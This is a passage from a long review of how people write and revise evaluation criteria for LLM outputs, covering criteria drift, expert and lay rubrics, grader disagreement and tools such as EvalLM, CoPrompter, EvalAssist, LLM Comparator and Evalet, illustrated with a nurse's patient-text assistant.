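Gewirtz's argument supports the view that a builder can grade sensibly without a complete rubric, but it does not show that her criteria will keep changing. The argument is about what we can reasonably expect of judges, and whether a rule eventually settles is a separate, factual question. Courts are also a poor guide to how often criteria change, because supreme courts usually hear disputes that existing rules did not resolve. Most of the outputs the nurse grades will be routine, and a rare one might raise a new question without changing her rule about doses.

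Criteria are most likely to settle if drift is mainly discovery, because a builder who keeps grading should find fewer and fewer new kinds of fault. But this can take longer than a typical session. If a fault appears in one output in 50, the nurse has only about a 28% chance of seeing it in 16 random outputs, so her criteria could seem settled only because she hasn't seen the next fault yet. If drift is mainly adaptation, grading more of one model's outputs would also settle her criteria, but only until she changed the model.

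A narrower task should also help, since its outputs can go wrong in fewer ways. But participants' criteria still changed on the EvalGen task, which was already narrow. That task lacked a clear purpose, and having one may matter as much as keeping the task narrow.

Some researchers prefer to define a criterion before measuring it. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that broad, contested concepts such as fairness or creativity need an explicit, structured definition in measurable terms, because otherwise it is unclear what an evaluation should measure or how to interpret its results. People can start with a definition and still learn from outputs. If the nurse writes that "not frightening" means never mentioning death or disability without advice on what to do, a later output may show her that the definition is wrong, and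 she can then see exactly what she has changed. But a written definition could also make her stick with a poor first attempt, as a wish for consistency did with one EvalGen participant.

A longer study could test both explanations. Builders would grade one model's outputs for several hours, with some outputs repeated without their knowledge to measure inconsistency, and researchers would record each change to the criteria. If changes became rare, the builders would then grade another model's outputs. If criteria change through discovery, builders should add a few for new kinds of fault, but if they change through adaptation, builders should start revising criteria that had been stable for hours.

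## Do experts, lay users and builders arrive at the same criteria?

Even if the nurse's criteria stop changing, a surgeon on her ward or a patient who has to follow the text at home might settle on different ones. In ChainForge's lab study, participants split 8–7–6 over which model was best, even though the researchers had supplied both criteria. People who write their own criteria can also disagree about the criteria themselves.

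### Dietitians, teachers, clients and models

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* compares the criteria that subject experts, lay users and models write for the same tasks. The experts were five registered dietitians, with an average of about twelve years' experience, and five mathematics teachers, with an average of about eight. Of the ten lay users, five had consulted a dietitian or nutritionist and five had had help from a tutor or teaching assistant. None of the experts had written criteria for an LLM before, and only one lay user had experience writing evaluation criteria. The paper does not report whether any of the participants could program.

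Each person worked through three scenarios in one field. The nutrition scenarios concerned breakfast cereal, Crohn's disease and weight loss. In the mathematics scenarios, the model had to give a hint, respond to a pupil's error or explain quadratic equations. For each scenario, people spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone. They then spent about 15 minutes reading one output from each of three models and adding or revising criteria. The researchers gave the same two-step task to five LLMs.

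The experts' criteria went well beyond the prompt. One dietitian wanted the model to recommend only cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily amount of added sugar and at least 10% of the fibre and protein. Teachers named particular solution methods. Lay users cared more about whether they could use the answer, and asked for plain language, clear headings and food they could afford. The LLMs' criteria mostly restated the prompt, for instance by requiring clear advice suited to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease.

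Some of the experts' criteria contradicted the models'. After reading the outputs, one dietitian ruled out the term "glycemic index", while a criterion from Claude 3.5 Sonnet required the response to explain how refined grains relate to glycemic index. One teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, but a criterion from GPT-4o called for a breakdown of the next steps. These models date from 2024 and had only brief instructions, so a current model with a better prompt might write criteria closer to an expert's, but it would still need evidence that a pupil learns more from a hint that stops early.

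### What changed once people saw outputs

The table gives the average number of nutrition criteria per person, or per model, before and after the outputs appeared.

| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians | Lay users | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 → 4.2 | 5.4 → 2.4 | 10.0 → 6.4 |
| Asking follow-up questions | 2.6 → 0.6 | 0 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |
| Personalisation | 2.2 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 0.4 | 2.4 → 1.2 |
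| Correct allergens | 1.6 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.6 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Understandable output | 0 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 0.4 → 0.2 |

When the dietitians had seen only the prompts, they wrote no criteria about whether a client could understand the answer or how it should look on the page. After they had read outputs, these two subjects made up more than a fifth of their new and revised criteria (5.6 of 25.6), and they wrote far fewer criteria about follow-up questions, personalisation and allergens. In mathematics, lay users' criteria about giving examples fell from 2.0 to 0.2.

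These falls don't necessarily support the researchers' suggestion that the outputs narrowed people's attention, because the second number covers only criteria that people added or revised. A dietitian who had already written a rule about allergens had no reason to write it again, so a smaller number doesn't show that she cared less. To find out whether she did, the researchers would have had to ask people to rank their whole list of criteria before and after reading the outputs.

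The researchers were unsure whether the changes were genuine drift because participants may have overfitted their criteria to the outputs they saw, much as a machine-learning model can match its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. For example, after seeing an output that began by saying the cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added that the verdict should come right away. That could be a good general rule or just a description of an output she liked. Criteria from all three groups also became more alike in the second step, as would be expected if everyone was reacting to the same texts.

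Besides copying what they saw, people wrote rules against faults in the outputs. One dietitian banned the paleo diet and carb cycling after an output recommended them, and others added rules about missing information. These rules still depended on which faults happened to appear. Everyone in a field read the same outputs, so we cannot tell from the study which criteria they would have written whichever outputs they read. If half the dietitians had read a different set, the researchers could have checked which new rules both halves wrote.

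### A staged workflow

To reduce this risk, the researchers propose involving each group at a different stage. Experts write criteria first, from the task alone, so that the list reflects their profession's standards. If the budget allows, they return later to read outputs slowly and mark errors and omissions, instead of ranking them quickly. Lay users contribute while they test the product's usability, which adds little cost because many teams run such tests anyway. LLMs draft routine checks from the prompt without seeing any outputs, and help people turn vague preferences into statements a judge can apply. The researchers would leave some criteria vague, because participants occasionally kept one broad deliberately to mark a point for people to discuss.

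Nobody has yet tried the workflow on a real project, and the researchers did not test whether criteria from any of the three sources lead to more reliable scores. The first stage also conflicts with the advice of the EvalGen participant who wanted everyone to read at least 20 outputs before choosing criteria. The dietitians' results partly support both views, since they knew their sugar limits before reading any outputs but overlooked readability until they had read some. The nurse could write a list first, keep a dated copy and then read outputs. She would at least know which rules came from her training and which came from reading one model's outputs.

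### When developers take over the grading

A team with limited time may have trouble keeping experts involved at all. Four of the five researchers behind the staged workflow also wrote the ethnographic study of the university team that built a chatbot to advise instructors. In that study, by Szymanski and colleagues, three developers who had worked on LLMs but were not experts in teaching drafted a rubric from online advice about good practice. One of them expected the rubric to reach about six out of ten and thought experts could raise that to nine.

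The developers then held three 90-minute workshops with two teaching experts in each. The experts edited the draft, compared the chatbot's outputs with an LLM judge's scores, and then tried the chatbot themselves. Where they disagreed with the judge, they reworded criteria, adjusted the numerical scales and added context. The rubric became more descriptive, but its structure stayed much the same. Trying the chatbot led to no major changes.

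Nobody could rerun the judge during a workshop to see whether an edit had changed its scores, so the experts had little reason to make larger edits. Their small edits therefore don't show that the first draft was nearly right. Some experts also lost track of the task. One found it hard to remember that the judge was evaluating the chatbot while the experts were evaluating the criteria. Another wanted to receive the criteria in advance, and a third asked to change the wording live and see how the scores changed.

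Much of this editing was probably not criteria drift. An expert may reword a criterion because a judge misread it, while still holding the same standard. A record of changes to a rubric therefore doesn't show which edits were changes of mind and which were repairs to the instructions, unless people write down why they made each one.

After the workshops, the developers made most of the decisions. They had asked experts to grade outputs with the rubric, but reading whole conversations and justifying every rating was tedious. The developers took over the grading, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. Szymanski and colleagues do not report how often the developers' grades matched the experts', so the effect of this substitution on the grades is unknown. The developers also tried different prompts for the judge until its rankings came closer to the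 manual rankings, some of which the developers had now produced themselves.

When most outputs had perfect scores on a criterion, the technical lead took this as a sign that the criterion might not matter, and looked for another that separated the models better. That is sensible for choosing between two models, but it is a poor way to decide what an assistant must do. If both of the nurse's prompts preserve every dose, the dose check can't help her choose between them, but she still needs it in case her next edit changes or drops a dose.

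### The same rubric in different hands

Changing the grader can change the scores a great deal, even if the rubric stays the same. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a preliminary working paper, measured this effect for Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, roughly two weeks apart. The rubric had nine groups of items, including latency (delays in the conversation), conversation structure and video freezes. Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch, and reviewer B scored about half of each batch from late May onwards. A third reviewer scored part of one batch.

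Differences between batches explained only 1.4% of the variance in the recordings' overall scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%, so knowing who had graded a recording helped much more in predicting its score than knowing which fortnight it came from. Batch and reviewer together still left about 84% of the variance unexplained. The gap between the two also depends on the assistant and the reviewers studied. Zara changed little from batch to batch, and with a less stable agent or more similar reviewers, the batch would have mattered more relative to the reviewer.

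Reviewer B's overall scores were 0.79 standard deviations below A's within the same batches. (The standard deviation measures how far scores typically are from their average.) But B was more lenient about critical failures, such as a dropped session, and flagged them in 2.0% of recordings, compared with 5.0% for A. Some of that gap arose because B joined late and the two reviewers covered different periods, but B's rate was still 2.2 percentage points lower within the same batches.

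Raising all of B's scores by the same amount would not make them match A's, because B's strictness varied by item. B scored 1.40 standard deviations below A on latency and 0.13 below on conversation structure. If micro1 added 0.79 standard deviations to every score B gave, B's latency scores would still be 0.61 below A's, and the structure scores would be 0.66 above. The firm might then assign its engineers to the wrong problem. Treating B as generally too strict would also mean discounting some of the critical failures B reported, although B already reported fewer than A.

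The two reviewers agreed closely on events, such as whether the video froze, but less closely on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. If the nurse shared her grading with a colleague, they would probably agree on whether a dose was missing but disagree on whether a text was frightening, so she would have to compare their grades one criterion at a time.

A new grader can also hide a real change. The raw average of Zara's scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewers, the rise was 0.102 a month. B's arrival had pulled the average down just as the agent seemed to be getting better. The adjustment is only approximate, because B's gap varied between 0.53 and 0.90 from batch to batch. It also can't show which reviewer was right, or distinguish an improving agent from both reviewers gradually becoming more lenient.

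### Whose criteria should count?

Reviewers A and B had the same rubric. The people affected by an assistant may want a different one, and a tool that matches its checks to the builder's grades cannot detect the difference. If the nurse never thinks about patients who read little English, all her checks could agree with her grades, giving an alignment score of 1.00, even if her assistant failed those patients every time.

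Criteria written by a model can also have gaps like this. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues studied pictures of culturally important objects, not assistants. They asked GPT-4o to write criteria for a good picture of a braille notetaker, an electronic device that blind people read by touch. GPT-4o's rubric required a display for visual feedback. But ten blind and low-vision people in the UK judged such pictures partly by whether a blind person could use the object.

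The researchers also held workshops with nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, two southern Indian states. GPT-4o's rubric for a traditional saree from Kerala overlapped substantially with the one based on the workshops, so a model's criteria are sometimes close to those drawn from people. But a builder who knew nothing about sarees or notetakers would not have known which rubric to trust.

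Community members also disagreed with one another, giving conflicting judgments on 33% of the workshop images. Johnson and colleagues left highly contested criteria out of the rubrics, including one about red reflective tape on a guide cane, and acknowledge that this choice reflects their own values. Omitting such criteria makes a rubric easier to apply, but it can remove something that matters a great deal to a few people. If two of the nurse's patients needed pictures of their tablets and the other eight found pictures childish, a rubric made this way might not mention pictures.

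Input from more people can also change which situations a builder tests. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Indian health organisations about what people ask chatbots and what makes a good answer. Fifteen regular chatbot users, all native speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam, then wrote 810 health questions. One user asked what to do when older women at home say that a mother should breastfeed immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. A builder working from medical textbooks might test for the correct advice on breastfeeding but not consider the disagreement between family and doctors.

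Twenty-three native speakers then graded answers from three models, using a rubric drawn from the organisations' advice. When they compared answers in pairs, they preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o as a judge preferred Sarvam-M, so a builder who relied on GPT-4o would have picked a different model. On individual answers, the two LLM judges' scores correlated at only about 0.13 with people's scores, but at about 0.40 with each other's. The correlation with people's scores was low partly because the judges gave nearly everything high marks, which left little variation to compare.

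The study had a narrow range of users. The question writers were 19 to 36 years old, and all but one had been to university. The graders judged accuracy by general knowledge, so an answer could seem trustworthy to the people it was meant for and still be medically wrong. Hamna and colleagues acknowledge that writing reference answers would have needed health experts.

Some projects give users more say in what to evaluate. *MonitrLLM* (2026) argues that evaluation should start from a community's own tasks and its own definition of success. *Practitioner Voices Summit* (2026) describes an exercise in which teachers wrote personal rubrics for AI tools. The organisers encouraged the teachers to include their values, and the teachers shared drafts with a partner before revising. Starting with separate rubrics lets people see where they differ before anyone combines the results.

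For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes the behavior it wants. OpenAI reports that people largely agreed with the Model Spec and that it made changes based on the disagreements. But people who agree on a general principle, such as that health advice should be clear, may still disagree about details, such as whether to list every rare side effect.

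### The case for one decider

Collecting all these views takes time, and someone still has to decide what to do with them. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), part of an online guide to evaluation, recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one subject expert as a "benevolent dictator" on quality. Having one decision-maker avoids conflicting grades and stalled decisions, and the expert can still take advice. hamel.dev's *What’s a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025) adds that the expert should understand the users.

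The study of Zara gives this advice some support. Reviewer A graded recordings in every batch, so Zhang and Esposito could follow the agent's progress on one person's scale. Another reason for builders to have control is that they are responsible for what their assistants say. If the nurse's patients preferred a text without its warning about bleeding, she would have to overrule them.

One person can grade consistently and still miss the same fault every time. Knowing a subject also doesn't guarantee understanding its users. In the nutrition scenarios, clients raised understandability and formatting before they saw any outputs, but the dietitians did not. None of these studies compared an assistant built to one person's criteria with one built with wider input, so it is unclear how much better the second would be.

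The nurse can make the final decision and still ask patients what she has missed. If she picks a few at random, she could easily miss a difficulty that one patient in ten has, so she should make sure to include someone with poor sight and someone who reads little English.

How much patients' answers should count depends on the criterion. If the nurse finds a sentence clear but three of five patients misread it, the sentence is unclear. Patients' preferences should not affect whether the text may round the dose of a blood thinner. Tone is harder to settle, because some patients want blunt warnings and others find them frightening, and neither group is wrong. The nurse could choose one tone for everybody, or add a field to her prompt template for how much detail each patient wants.

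## How do other tools help people write and revise rubrics for LLM judges?

Someone has to word the nurse's criteria so that an LLM judge can apply them. "The tone is reassuring" may seem clear to her, but a judge will fill in whatever the sentence leaves out. EvalGen drafts several checks and keeps the one that best fits her grades. Most other tools have her edit the criterion itself after she has seen how a judge interprets it. They differ in what she reads before editing and in what happens to earlier verdicts afterwards.

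Suppose her assistant has written two texts for the same patient. One says, "Some bruising is normal. If the wound turns red, ring the ward at any hour and a nurse will answer." The other says, "Don't worry, you will be fine! Check for redness every day, because an infected wound can kill." The first is calm, and the second is cheerful until its last few words. She has never had to define "reassuring", so she is not sure how far the second text falls short.

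### Getting a criterion into words

People who write prompts for a living also start with loose criteria. *EvalLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with eight prompt designers, including graduate students, research scientists, a data scientist and the head of a startup. All eight evaluated outputs by reading them, and they tried each revision on only one to three inputs. Four looked only at the criteria they thought most important. Five had added criteria after noticing something in the outputs they wanted to fix or improve. The interviews relied on recollection rather than observation, but they are early support for criteria drift from a different group of people, since the paper appeared seven months before Shankar and colleagues named the phenomenon.

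In EvalLM, the user writes two alternative prompts and a list of criteria in ordinary language. The tool runs both prompts on a sample of inputs, and an LLM judge compares the results on each criterion and explains its assessment. An LLM also reviews the criteria and suggests more specific versions. For example, it might replace "the tone is reassuring" with "says which symptoms are normal" and "says who will help".

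Twelve people improved prompts both with EvalLM and with a version in which they evaluated outputs by hand. With EvalLM, they examined twice as many outputs, wrote more varied criteria, were happier with those criteria, and tested 59% fewer changes before they were satisfied with a prompt. The 59% figure does not by itself show that the final prompts were better, because people would also stop revising sooner if an LLM judge rated their prompts too highly.

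CoPrompter (Joshi, Shahid and colleagues, 2024), developed at Adobe, starts from instructions the user has already written. In the paper's survey of 28 prompt engineers, most said that a good prompt took at least ten attempts and required evaluating at least 40 outputs. CoPrompter uses GPT-4o to split the instructions into single requirements and turn each one into a question with an expected answer. For example, "Use short sentences and keep every dose" would become "Are the sentences short?" and "Does the text keep every dose?", with "yes" expected for both. Code checks anything it can count, such as words, and an LLM judge answers the other questions. Some questions need both. To check that a conclusion has fewer than 50 words, the judge finds the conclusion and code counts the words.

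CoPrompter also labels some questions as subjective and offers several interpretations of each, with a good and a bad example. In one case from the paper, advice that is "easy to remember" could mean advice in simple language or with a memory aid. For "reassuring", the nurse might see "comforts the patient" and "explains what to do". She would then learn that her word was ambiguous before reading any outputs. But a model writes the interpretations, and it might leave out what her patients find reassuring.

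Eight prompt engineers tried CoPrompter in sessions of 75 to 90 minutes. They wrote prompts for articles, with 12 to 20 instructions in each prompt. They rated the tool's usability at 81 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire where software averages 68. They thought it was better than trial and error, but they did not do the same task without it, so they were comparing it with their memories of their usual work.

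Some participants revised their criteria as soon as they saw their instructions as a list of questions, before the tool had produced any outputs. One realised that the article should end with a poem. Others made changes after reading outputs. One participant replaced a question about whether the article engaged photographers of all ages with one about whether it explained the app's relevance to older photographers and highlighted features for younger ones. Seeing their own instructions paraphrased can be enough to make people reconsider, which makes it harder to know how much of the change in criteria with any of these tools comes from grading.

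CoPrompter's overall score is easy to misread because it counts only the criteria that every output met. If an assistant meets each of ten criteria in nine outputs out of ten, it passes 90% of the individual checks but scores 0% overall. The score also tends to fall as the user generates more outputs, even if the assistant is no worse. If each criterion holds in 95% of outputs, the expected score is about 77% with five outputs and 60% with ten. The separate percentages for each criterion do not have this problem.

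### Scoring one output at a time

*Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) presents EvaluLLM, a tool for customising an LLM judge. Eight domain experts interviewed for the paper needed help developing criteria that would make the judge match their preferences. *MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty and adds that people's preferences keep changing. EvaluLLM's successor, EvalAssist, is a web tool from IBM Research that focuses on the wording of criteria. Users write prompts and generate outputs in other software.

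EvalAssist offers two ways to judge outputs. In one, direct assessment, the user writes a question and the answers the judge may choose from. The nurse might enter "Is the tone reassuring?" with the options "yes", "somewhat" and "no". She pastes in her outputs and can record the answer she expects for each. The judge writes an assessment of each output before picking an option. EvalAssist then shows a short explanation and, if the nurse recorded an expected answer, whether the judge agrees with it.

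Suppose the judge answers "yes" for the cheerful text because it tells the patient not to worry, but the nurse expected "somewhat". The explanation shows her that the judge is giving credit for comforting words and ignoring the remark about death. She could add to the rubric that a reassuring text does not mention death. If she hadn't written down her own answer first, the judge's "yes" might have seemed reasonable.

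Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested *EvalAssist* with 15 IBM employees. Some participants changed their expected answers to match the judge's after its explanations convinced them. One said the judge applied their own criterion more accurately than they did. An explanation can be a good reason to change an answer if it points to a real mistake.

The participants were engineers, data scientists and researchers who had evaluated models before. Each evaluated article summaries, invitations to an office party and answers from a human-resources chatbot, once by direct assessment and once by comparing outputs in pairs. They could rewrite a criterion and rerun the judge as often as they liked, and stopped when satisfied. They ran 131 evaluations in 90 tasks, so in many tasks they must have accepted the judge's first set of results.

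EvalAssist logged each revision, so it gives a more detailed record of how people edit criteria than the EvalGen study. In direct assessment, the most common change was to make a definition more specific (37%), followed by switching to a different judge model (18%). Some participants cut a scale from three options to two, while others added options or defined them more fully. A few made their criteria more general. As with the rubric edits that Szymanski and colleagues saw, we can't tell from the log whether participants had changed their minds or were fixing the wording.

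The participants also meant different things by the same word. The invitation had to be "inclusive", which some took to mean mentioning every holiday and others mentioning none. One participant decided that an inclusive gift exchange should stay within a $40 budget. A judge given only the word "inclusive" would have had to pick one of these meanings.

More specific criteria were not always better, because some fitted one article so closely that they would not have worked for summaries of any other. The nurse could make this mistake by defining a reassuring text as one that says bruising is normal. That definition would suit her current patient but not someone recovering from a cataract operation. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people varied examples while they write criteria. They did not do this in their own tasks, which may be partly why the criteria became so narrow.

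### Choosing between two outputs

In EvalAssist's other method, pairwise comparison, the judge compares every output with every other and ranks them by the share of comparisons each one wins. The criterion can be a single sentence, with no scale. The number of comparisons grows quickly:

comparisons = outputs × (outputs − 1) ÷ 2

Comparing every pair of 20 outputs takes 190 judgments, while assessing each output directly takes 20. EvalAssist doubles both numbers because it repeats each judgment with the options or outputs in a different order to check whether position affects the verdict.

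When a criterion is vague, choosing the better output is often easier than setting a standard. The nurse may not know whether the cheerful text deserves "somewhat" or "no", but she can probably tell that the calm one is more reassuring. When she asks herself why, she may realise that she values a promise of help more than a cheerful opening. She still can't tell from the comparison whether the calm text is good enough, because, as one of Ashktorab and colleagues' participants pointed out, outputs can be ranked even when all of them are bad.

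Participants ran the judge an average of 0.72 more times per task with direct assessment than with pairwise comparison. They also rated its explanations 0.73 points more helpful on a five-point scale, but EvalAssist made those explanations easier to find. Seven participants preferred direct assessment, four preferred pairwise comparison and four said it depended on the task. The extra evaluations are not necessarily a good sign, because direct assessment has more parts to adjust and people may have rerun it because their scales needed fixing.

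EvalLM's judge also works by comparison, but it compares two prompts on each criterion separately. If the nurse added "sound friendly" to one prompt, EvalLM could show her that the texts had become warmer but less precise about doses, which she couldn't see from a single overall winner.

Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024) built *LLM Comparator*, a different sort of comparison tool, for Google teams to use after an LLM judge has finished. These teams wanted to know why a new model had done better or worse than an old one. They had LLM judges compare the two models' outputs on hundreds or thousands of prompts, then read the results in spreadsheets, which are awkward for long texts.

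The judge rates each pair several times on a scale from 1.5 ("A is much better") to −1.5 ("B is much better"), and gives a reason each time. The software averages the ratings and counts anything above 0.3 as a win for A, anything below −0.3 as a win for B, and anything else as a tie. For example, if four of six ratings are "A is better" (1 each) and two are "B is better" (−1 each), the average is 0.33 and A wins. If those two were "B is much better" instead, the average would be 0.17, which is a tie.

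LLM Comparator summarises only the reasons that favour the winning side of each result. In the first example, the user would have to open the individual ratings to see why two of the six favoured B. The tool also groups the reasons from all the prompts into themes, such as "is more concise", and counts how often each theme appears when A wins and when B wins. Users can add their own themes.

This could help someone who has no criteria yet. If the nurse compared two models and saw "offers practical help" among the main reasons for preferring one, she might recognise part of what she meant by reassuring. She could also add "is more reassuring" as a theme, but the tool would only count the judge's existing reasons that were close to that phrase. If those reasons didn't mention tone, the count would be near zero for both models, however much their tone differed.

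Kahng and colleagues watched six Google engineers, researchers and data scientists use the tool on evaluations they had recently run. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, including interviews and a tutorial. One participant hid the judge's scores and tried to predict them before looking. Another read the outputs that had scored worst for their own model, because the judge was not always right. Three looked for particular faults they had learned to expect from models, such as apologies that signal a refusal. The study shows how specialists worked with the tool, but it had no comparison condition, so it cannot show whether the tool led them to better conclusions. More than 400 people at Google used the tool in its first three months, which is evidence of demand, though it does not show that the tool is accurate.

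### Tracing a score to particular phrases

Evalet, a later system from some of the people who made EvalLM, has a judge label the relevant phrases in each output. With only a score of 3 out of 5 for tone, the nurse can't see which words lowered it. The judge's explanation may help, but she then has to find the passage it refers to in every output.

*EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called functional fragmentation. For each criterion, an LLM picks out the relevant fragments of an output and writes a short label for what each one does. It then rates each fragment's function as positive or negative and explains the rating. The output's score is the share of functions rated positive. One example in the paper is an explanation of the immune system for a young child, in which T cells shoot "microscopic guns". The phrase counts in favor of the text on engagement because it personifies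 the cells, but against it on age appropriateness because it is war imagery.

In the cheerful text, Evalet might label "Don't worry, you will be fine" as offering comfort and rate it positive. It might label "an infected wound can kill" as raising the fear of death and rate it negative, so the text would score 50%. In the calm text, it might find one phrase that describes a symptom as normal and another that promises help, and rate both positive, for a score of 100%. The nurse would then have a list of things that could make a text reassuring. She might decide that "you will be fine" should not count, because nobody can promise it.

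Evalet also places similar functions from different outputs near one another on a map, even if their wording differs. With a hundred texts, she could see how often her assistant promises help and whether the judge rates such promises consistently. Both patterns would be hard to find in a list of a hundred scores.

But the method is weak on this criterion, because tone often belongs to a whole text rather than to any phrase in it. A series of polite sentences can still be brusque. Kim and colleagues list tone among the qualities of whole outputs that Evalet does not yet capture, and suggest adding a separate step for it. Evalet also weights all functions equally. If the cheerful text had four comforting phrases and one about death, it would score 80%, even if the patient remembered only the phrase about death.

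The judge may also overlook fragments, which leaves the user nothing to check. Kim and colleagues tested for this on machine-written passages in which people had marked errors. Evalet's method found 90% of the marked sentences, compared with 84% for a judge that scored the whole text before picking out fragments. About 61% of what each method picked out matched the human marks. The marked errors involved language, fact and readability, so the results may not carry over to tone.

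In the user study, ten people who had worked on LLM projects reviewed a judge's verdicts on 100 horror stories and 100 advertisements. Each person saw fragment labels for one set and an overall score and explanation for each output in the other. With fragment labels, they listed an average of 3.4 problems in the judge's verdicts, 48% more than the 2.3 they listed without them. They listed fewer problems in the outputs themselves (2.7 against 3.6), though that difference could be chance, and they felt more able to fix the problems they found.

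Some participants said they lost sight of the whole text when they worked with fragments, and missed being able to compare structure and coherence. Fragment labels would probably help the nurse most in working out what she means by "reassuring", but she would still need to read whole texts to find out whether her definition works.

### When the criterion changes

If she now rewrites her criterion as "says what is normal and who will help, without promising a good outcome", the judge has to assess the outputs again, and her own earlier opinions of them may also be out of date. The tools help much more with rerunning the judge than with updating her opinions.

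In EvalAssist, she can run the judge again and compare the new results with her expected answers. But she gave those answers when "reassuring" meant something else to her. If she expected "somewhat" for the cheerful text and would now say "no", a judge that answers "no" will appear to disagree with her. Agreement can also rise when neither the criterion nor the judge has changed. If the judge agrees with her on seven outputs out of ten, and she changes her other three answers to match the judge's after reading its explanations, agreement rises to 100%. To tell these cases apart, she would need a copy of her original answers and a note of why she changed each one.

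CoPrompter's users state the right answer to each question rather than grading outputs, so they have no grades that could go out of date. The tool tracks edits and uses the latest saved criteria in the next evaluation. If a user changes a criterion and also reruns her prompt, she gets new outputs, and a higher score could come from the new criterion, the new outputs or a change to the prompt. Participants often edited both their prompts and their criteria between runs, so their rising scores are weak evidence that the prompts improved. A user could avoid this problem by uploading a fixed set of texts to the screen for sample outputs and testing each version of the criterion on those.

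Evalet lets users correct the judge without rewriting the criterion. They mark a fragment as an example to rate positively, rate negatively or ignore, and the judge receives these examples the next time it runs. The map then shows the old examples among the new results, so users can see whether similar phrases now get the rating they wanted. If the nurse marks "you will be fine" as positive and later changes her mind, that example will still bias the judge towards her old view.

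Corrections like these don't always work. Kim and colleagues gave participants two known faults in the judge's verdicts to fix, then tested the revised criteria on new texts. The fixes worked in 77% of cases with fragment labels and 73% without for advertisements, but in only 25% and 38% for horror stories. Some of the fragments Evalet had extracted were several sentences long, and participants probably added them because of one short phrase. With five people in each group, the differences between the two versions mean little, but the low success rates for horror stories show that people can know what is wrong with a verdict and still fail to correct it.

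Of these tools, LLM Comparator changes an evaluation the least when a user adds a theme. It counts how many of the judge's existing reasons fit the theme and leaves the verdicts as they were. This is useful for exploring a large evaluation quickly, but anyone who wants verdicts based on the new theme has to run the judge again outside the tool.

### From research tools to everyday products

Professional teams have often made do with general-purpose software. Before LLM Comparator, Google's teams used spreadsheets and computational notebooks, which mix text with runnable code. One participant in Joshi and colleagues' study edited prompts inside a Python file, saved the outputs to another file and read them there. A nurse could use a spreadsheet but not the code.

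Web forms remove only some of the coding. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper about the same tool, reports more than 700 users within IBM. These users can define a criterion and test it on a few outputs without programming. To apply it to a large dataset, they download a notebook that contains the criterion and the code to run it. The nurse could settle what "reassuring" means on ten texts, but would probably need help from the hospital's IT department to check a thousand.

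Joshi and colleagues list promptfoo alongside ChainForge and EvalGen as a tool for evaluating outputs. Promptfoo is an open-source program that usually reads its prompts and checks from a configuration file. Writing this file takes less skill than programming, but ChainForge's makers wanted to spare people that kind of set-up.

When using promptfoo or a model provider's evaluation screens, the nurse would need to know whether a percentage describes her assistant or the judge. A pass rate is the share of outputs that the judge accepts. Agreement is the share on which she and the judge reach the same verdict, and the software can calculate it only if she has graded those outputs herself.

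The two can differ widely. Suppose a judge passes 18 of 20 texts, a pass rate of 90%. The nurse reads all 20 and finds six bad ones, including the two that the judge failed. She and the judge agree on 16 texts, or 80%, but the judge missed four of the six bad ones, so its coverage is only 0.33. A screen that showed only the pass rate would not reveal this. EvalAssist's column for expected answers would, provided she filled it in before reading the judge's verdicts.

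The table compares the research tools on these points, with EvalGen included for reference. None of the studies listed reports a participant who could not program.

| Tool | Who proposes criteria | What is graded | Are old grades revisited after a change? | Tested on people who cannot program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalGen | The user, an LLM or both | Whole outputs, by the user; single criteria, by code or a judge | Only if the user chooses to | No: nine experienced developers |
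| EvalLM | The user; an LLM suggests revisions | Outputs of two prompts on each criterion, by a judge | The judge evaluates again; the user checks its explanations | Not shown: designed for developers and researchers |
| LLM Comparator | An LLM finds themes in the judge's reasons; the user can add more | Pairs of outputs, by a judge | No: the tool only recounts the old reasons | No: six engineers, researchers and data scientists |
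| EvalAssist | The user, with a catalogue of examples | Single outputs or pairs, by a judge; the user can add expected results | The judge runs again; the user decides whether to change expected results | No: 15 engineers, data scientists and researchers |
| CoPrompter | An LLM, from the user's instructions; the user edits | Each output on each question, by code or a judge | The user has no grades of outputs to revisit | Not shown: eight industry prompt engineers |
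| Evalet | The user; an LLM finds functions within each criterion | Fragments of outputs, by a judge; the user can correct ratings | The judge runs again with the user's old corrections as examples | Not shown: ten people with experience of LLM projects |

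## Does an LLM judge apply the rubric it is given?

The nurse's new criterion is that a text should explain what is normal and who will help, without promising a good outcome. Suppose she runs the judge on 20 texts and it passes all of them, although five tell the patient "you will be fine".

Two different faults could produce this result. She may have left the part about promises out of the rubric, in which case the judge applied the rubric as written and she needs to edit it. Or the rubric may ban promises and the judge passed the five texts anyway, so she may need another judge. Both faults give a score of 100%, so she can't tell which one occurred from the score alone. Scores that are too low are also ambiguous, because a judge can fail good texts by misapplying the rubric or by correctly applying a requirement she doesn't care about.

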